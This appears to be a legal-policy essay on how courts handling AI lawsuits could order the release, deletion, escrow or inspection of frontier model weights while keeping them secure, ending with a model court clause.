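RAND calls for much stronger protections at each level, including two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that no developer could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

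A developer's weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. RAND warns that thieves can steal the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. By RAND's count, a leading model had leaked in a way that could not be undone at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice. Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of an early Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had given the customer. Both leaks followed authorized sharing rather than a break-in, so a judge should worry at least as much about approved access as about hackers.

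### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. No general US control on weights appears to have replaced it.

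The department can still restrict a particular model, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Publishing the weights would violate such an order, because anyone in the world could download them. Export rules can also limit who may inspect a model, because under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A restriction on a model could therefore bar some of the best experts from examining it.

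### Whether a release order would break these duties

The security duties mostly cover theft and unauthorised access, which don't include publishing a model under a court order. Under the EU code, signatories must protect a model until its weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted", so either remedy ends the security commitment. The commitment also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one people can already download, which would probably exempt many of the old models in long-running lawsuits.

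A conflict is more likely to come from safety duties, because Article 55 also requires developers to reduce systemic risks. Under the code, signatories may put a model on the market only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the way they release the model, including against people who train it further. A signatory that judged publication too dangerous could not obey both a release order and the code. Breaking a voluntary code is not in itself illegal, but the company would still have to comply with the Act. It might argue that publishing a model under a court order isn't "commercial activity" and so doesn't count as putting the model on the market.

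SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. A company ordered to release one would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the weights. If the company's own framework ruled out releasing such a model, releasing it would violate the framework and therefore the law. But the company can amend its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and a court order would be a good justification.

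New York's law came closer to a direct conflict. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the bill as first passed barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amendments replaced that ban with transparency duties like California's.

Different authorities would have to resolve these conflicts. A judge can interpret SB 53 but, before ordering a release, should ask for the view of the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under it. The company would need an export licence from the Commerce Department, because a judge cannot issue one. A court in an EU country would have to apply the AI Act itself and could refer a difficult question to the EU's Court of Justice.

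An American court has more freedom to disregard European law. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that an American judge can order a company to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids it, though the judge should weigh the other country's interests. Ordering a publication that reaches Europe goes much further than ordering disclosure to one opponent. The Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model afterwards, but by then people would have copies. The judge should therefore suspend publication until the other authorities have answered.

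### Inspection and expert access

The simplest way a remedy can weaken security is by creating a new copy of the weights. An expert testing for memorised books may ask for the weights on a drive but rarely needs them, because sending the model requests can answer most questions about what it has memorised. Some tests also require the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and a few require its internal signals or the right to train it further. A judge should grant the least access that will answer the question and have the expert work on the company's machines.

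The expert can then take away results without taking the model. Suppose the machine lets out no more than 10 megabytes a day, which is well over a million words of text. To extract a 1-terabyte model at that rate would take:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes a day = 100,000 days, or about 274 years

RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical for a company's everyday work. The limits are much more practical for a few experts writing a report. They wouldn't stop an expert from collecting enough of the model's answers to distil it, so the order should bar anyone from training another model on those answers.

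American courts already use similar precautions for source code, such as logs of who looked at what. Many protective orders also let a party object to an expert who works for a competitor. For weights, a judge could add background checks, which the EU code recommends for employees who may get access to unreleased weights.

The company shouldn't have full control over the experts' workspace, though. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company let the plaintiffs search its training data on machines it ran. In November 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers said OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their search results. A neutral party could prevent such losses by keeping backups of the experts' work, but not of the weights.

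A deletion audit creates a different weakness, because an auditor looking for hidden copies may need an account that can open almost every server in the company. A hacker who stole that account could find the weights quickly. The company's staff should run the searches themselves while the auditor watches, using temporary accounts that expire at the end of each session.

An auditor who checks a retraining run also sees the code and logs, which may reveal valuable training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain that such methods are harder to protect than weights because they can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Auditors can't be made to forget what they learn, so a court should choose ones who don't advise other AI developers and bar them from doing so for a year or two after the audit.

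### Custodians and bankrupt developers

If a court orders the company to transfer the weights to a custodian, perhaps to seal them instead of deleting them, both organisations have copies during the transfer. The company shouldn't destroy its own copy until the custodian confirms that the new one is complete. To limit the security risk, the company can send the encrypted drives and the key by separate routes and finish the transfer within a few days.

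A custodian that only stores a model can protect the weights better than the company could, because it has no customers to serve. RAND's SL5 design keeps weights on an isolated network except when the company is using them in its products. A custodian can keep them isolated from the start, although it still has to guard against burglary and dishonest staff.

The custodian may have no statutory duty to keep the weights secure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so they don't cover a custodian that only stores a model or a buyer that only runs one. The court has to impose security duties on the custodian directly and hold it accountable for breaking them.

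Bankruptcy is harder to control, partly because a different judge takes charge. A bankruptcy trustee has to raise money for creditors, and the weights may be the company's most valuable asset. Security staff may also leave, and cloud bills may go unpaid. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when the FTC ordered it to delete its algorithms, and Ross closed before its case ended.

American law provides some protection. A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits, but a government can generally continue to enforce health and safety rules. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property contaminated with toxic waste if doing so would violate laws protecting the public. A regulator could argue that the same reasoning applies to dangerous weights on a server whose bills are unpaid, though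 a court would first need a law that identifies the danger. The federal government can also block some sales to foreign buyers.

Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must renew its disclosure statement when the ownership of a frontier model changes. New York would therefore learn of a sale, but this requirement gives the state no power to approve the buyer. An order made before the company goes bankrupt can require notice of any sale and let the regulator object to a buyer with poor security. It can also make the company pay the custodian in advance, since the custodian might otherwise have to wait for payment with the other creditors.

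### When deletion makes the remaining copies safer

A deletion order improves security most when it removes badly protected copies. Suppose a company has 20 well-guarded copies, each with a 0.1% chance of theft in a year, and a contractor has one careless copy with a 5% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.999^20 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

Deleting all 20 guarded copies would lower this only to 5%. Deleting the contractor's copy would lower it to about 2%, and the company could go on using its model.

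Real thefts are correlated, since one stolen password might open all 20 copies, but that makes the contractor's copy an even larger share of the risk. Even a court that decides against deleting a model should therefore consider ordering the company to destroy its spare copies. RAND likewise recommends that developers keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and give fewer people access.

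Carrying out a deletion order can make theft easier in two ways. A thief who obtained the list of copies would know where to look, so the company should file the list confidentially and store it away from the weights. A notice asking customers to delete a model may also prompt some of them to save it, as users did when Civitai announced its ban. The company should disable customers' copies remotely, if it can, before it sends the notice.

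### Options between secrecy and publication

A court that wants outsiders to benefit from a model doesn't have to publish the weights.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | The company | Use the model, and perhaps study its internal signals | The company can obstruct them |
| Inspection on the premises | The company | Run agreed tests | Slow, and open to few people |
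| Escrow | The company and an escrow agent | Nothing until a set event occurs | One more copy to protect |
| Licences for vetted parties | The company and each licensee | Run and alter the model themselves | Any licensee can leak it |
| Delayed release | The company at first, then anyone | Nothing at first, then anything | The test may miss a danger |

Controlled access mainly suits researchers, and the EU code has useful terms for an order. Signatories must give independent evaluators suitable access, which may be online, on the company's premises or on hardware it supplies. They need permission to train models on what evaluators type, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms protect researchers against a company that resents giving them access. A court could extend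 the terms to historians or journalists and have someone other than the company choose who qualifies. SB 53 makes this easier, because giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate a model doesn't count as deploying it.

With escrow, the company deposits the weights with an agent before the case ends, and the agent hands them over only if a specified event occurs, such as a final judgment or the company's failure to keep its service running. This stops a company that expects to lose from publishing a damaged version or claiming to have lost the file. The agent should test that the deposited model works, since an encrypted file of random numbers looks the same as encrypted weights.

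Licensing lets more people use the model, but each licensee needs a copy. If 50 licensees each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%, and a leak would in effect publish them. RAND and its experts saw promise in confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the chip's owner cannot read. This could let a licensee run a model without being able to copy it, but RAND judged in 2024 that the technology was not ready for this use. Until a court has good evidence that the technology is ready, hosted access is the safer way to let rivals use the model.

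A court can use the EU code's comparison to time a delayed release, waiting until people can download a more capable model. It should apply the comparison separately to each dangerous ability, because overall scores are a poor measure of marginal risk. It should also repeat the test shortly before publication, since better training methods and tools can help attackers get more out of the same weights. The order also needs a final date, or the company will have to guard an ageing model indefinitely while both sides argue about the test.

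### A model clause

Suppose a court finds that a leading developer trained a model unlawfully, and decides that the public should have the model if it is safe to publish. The order could include this clause:

1. "The Weights" means the weights of the model, all its checkpoints, and every model the Company made by further training or merging them, in any format.
2. Until it has published or destroyed the Weights, the Company must protect them at RAND Security Level 3, or at the level its own safety framework requires if that is higher. It must report any suspected theft to the court within 72 hours.
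3. Nobody may make a new copy of the Weights except to run the Company's existing services or carry out paragraph 4. Experts must examine them on the Company's premises, and a neutral reviewer must approve anything the experts take away.
4. Within 30 days the Company must file a confidential list of all copies and deposit one encrypted copy with the Custodian. Once the Custodian has verified its copy, the Company must destroy all copies it does not need for its services or as evidence. The Custodian must obey paragraphs 2 and 3 and may not run the model without the court's permission.
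5. The Company must publish the final version of the model within 30 days after the court's expert finds that it would add nothing material to the dangerous abilities of models already available for download. If the expert has not made that finding within two years, the Company and the Custodian must destroy that version, except for any copy they must preserve as evidence.
6. The Company must give the court 60 days' notice before selling the Weights, and immediate notice if it becomes insolvent. No buyer may receive them until the court has approved its security.
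7. If the Company believes that another law forbids any step, it must tell the court within 14 days of learning of the conflict. It must not publish the model until the court has ruled.

Paragraph 1 is broad because a thief could use a checkpoint or a fine-tuned version as easily as the finished model. Paragraph 5 is narrower because an order to publish all "the Weights" could cover versions from before the model's safety training, or the company's newest product if engineers had built it from the old model.

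SL3 is a realistic minimum for paragraph 2. A template safety framework from METR sets the same minimum and requires more for riskier models. An order requiring SL5 for a model in public use would demand something RAND considered impossible. If the company has only reached SL2, the judge should require a plan to reach SL3 by a set date and order the company to take the model offline if it misses that date. An outside assessor should check the level because a judge can't.

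The reviewer in paragraph 3 should be neutral because the experts' notes may reveal their side's legal strategy, and the company should not be allowed to read them. Paragraph 4 fills the gap in the state laws by binding the custodian by name. The custodian should sign the order before receiving anything.

Paragraph 5 requires the model to be destroyed if the two-year deadline passes, because a mistaken deletion does less harm than a mistaken release. But this gives the company a reason to stall if it would rather lose the model than share it with competitors. The judge should therefore let the expert work from the custodian's copy and extend the deadline by the length of any delay the company causes.

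The bankruptcy court may not feel bound by paragraph 6, but a regulator that objects to a sale can cite it as an existing order. Under paragraph 7, a dispute with the EU or the Commerce Department delays only publication. The company must still guard the weights, and it can't use the dispute to justify keeping its spare copies.
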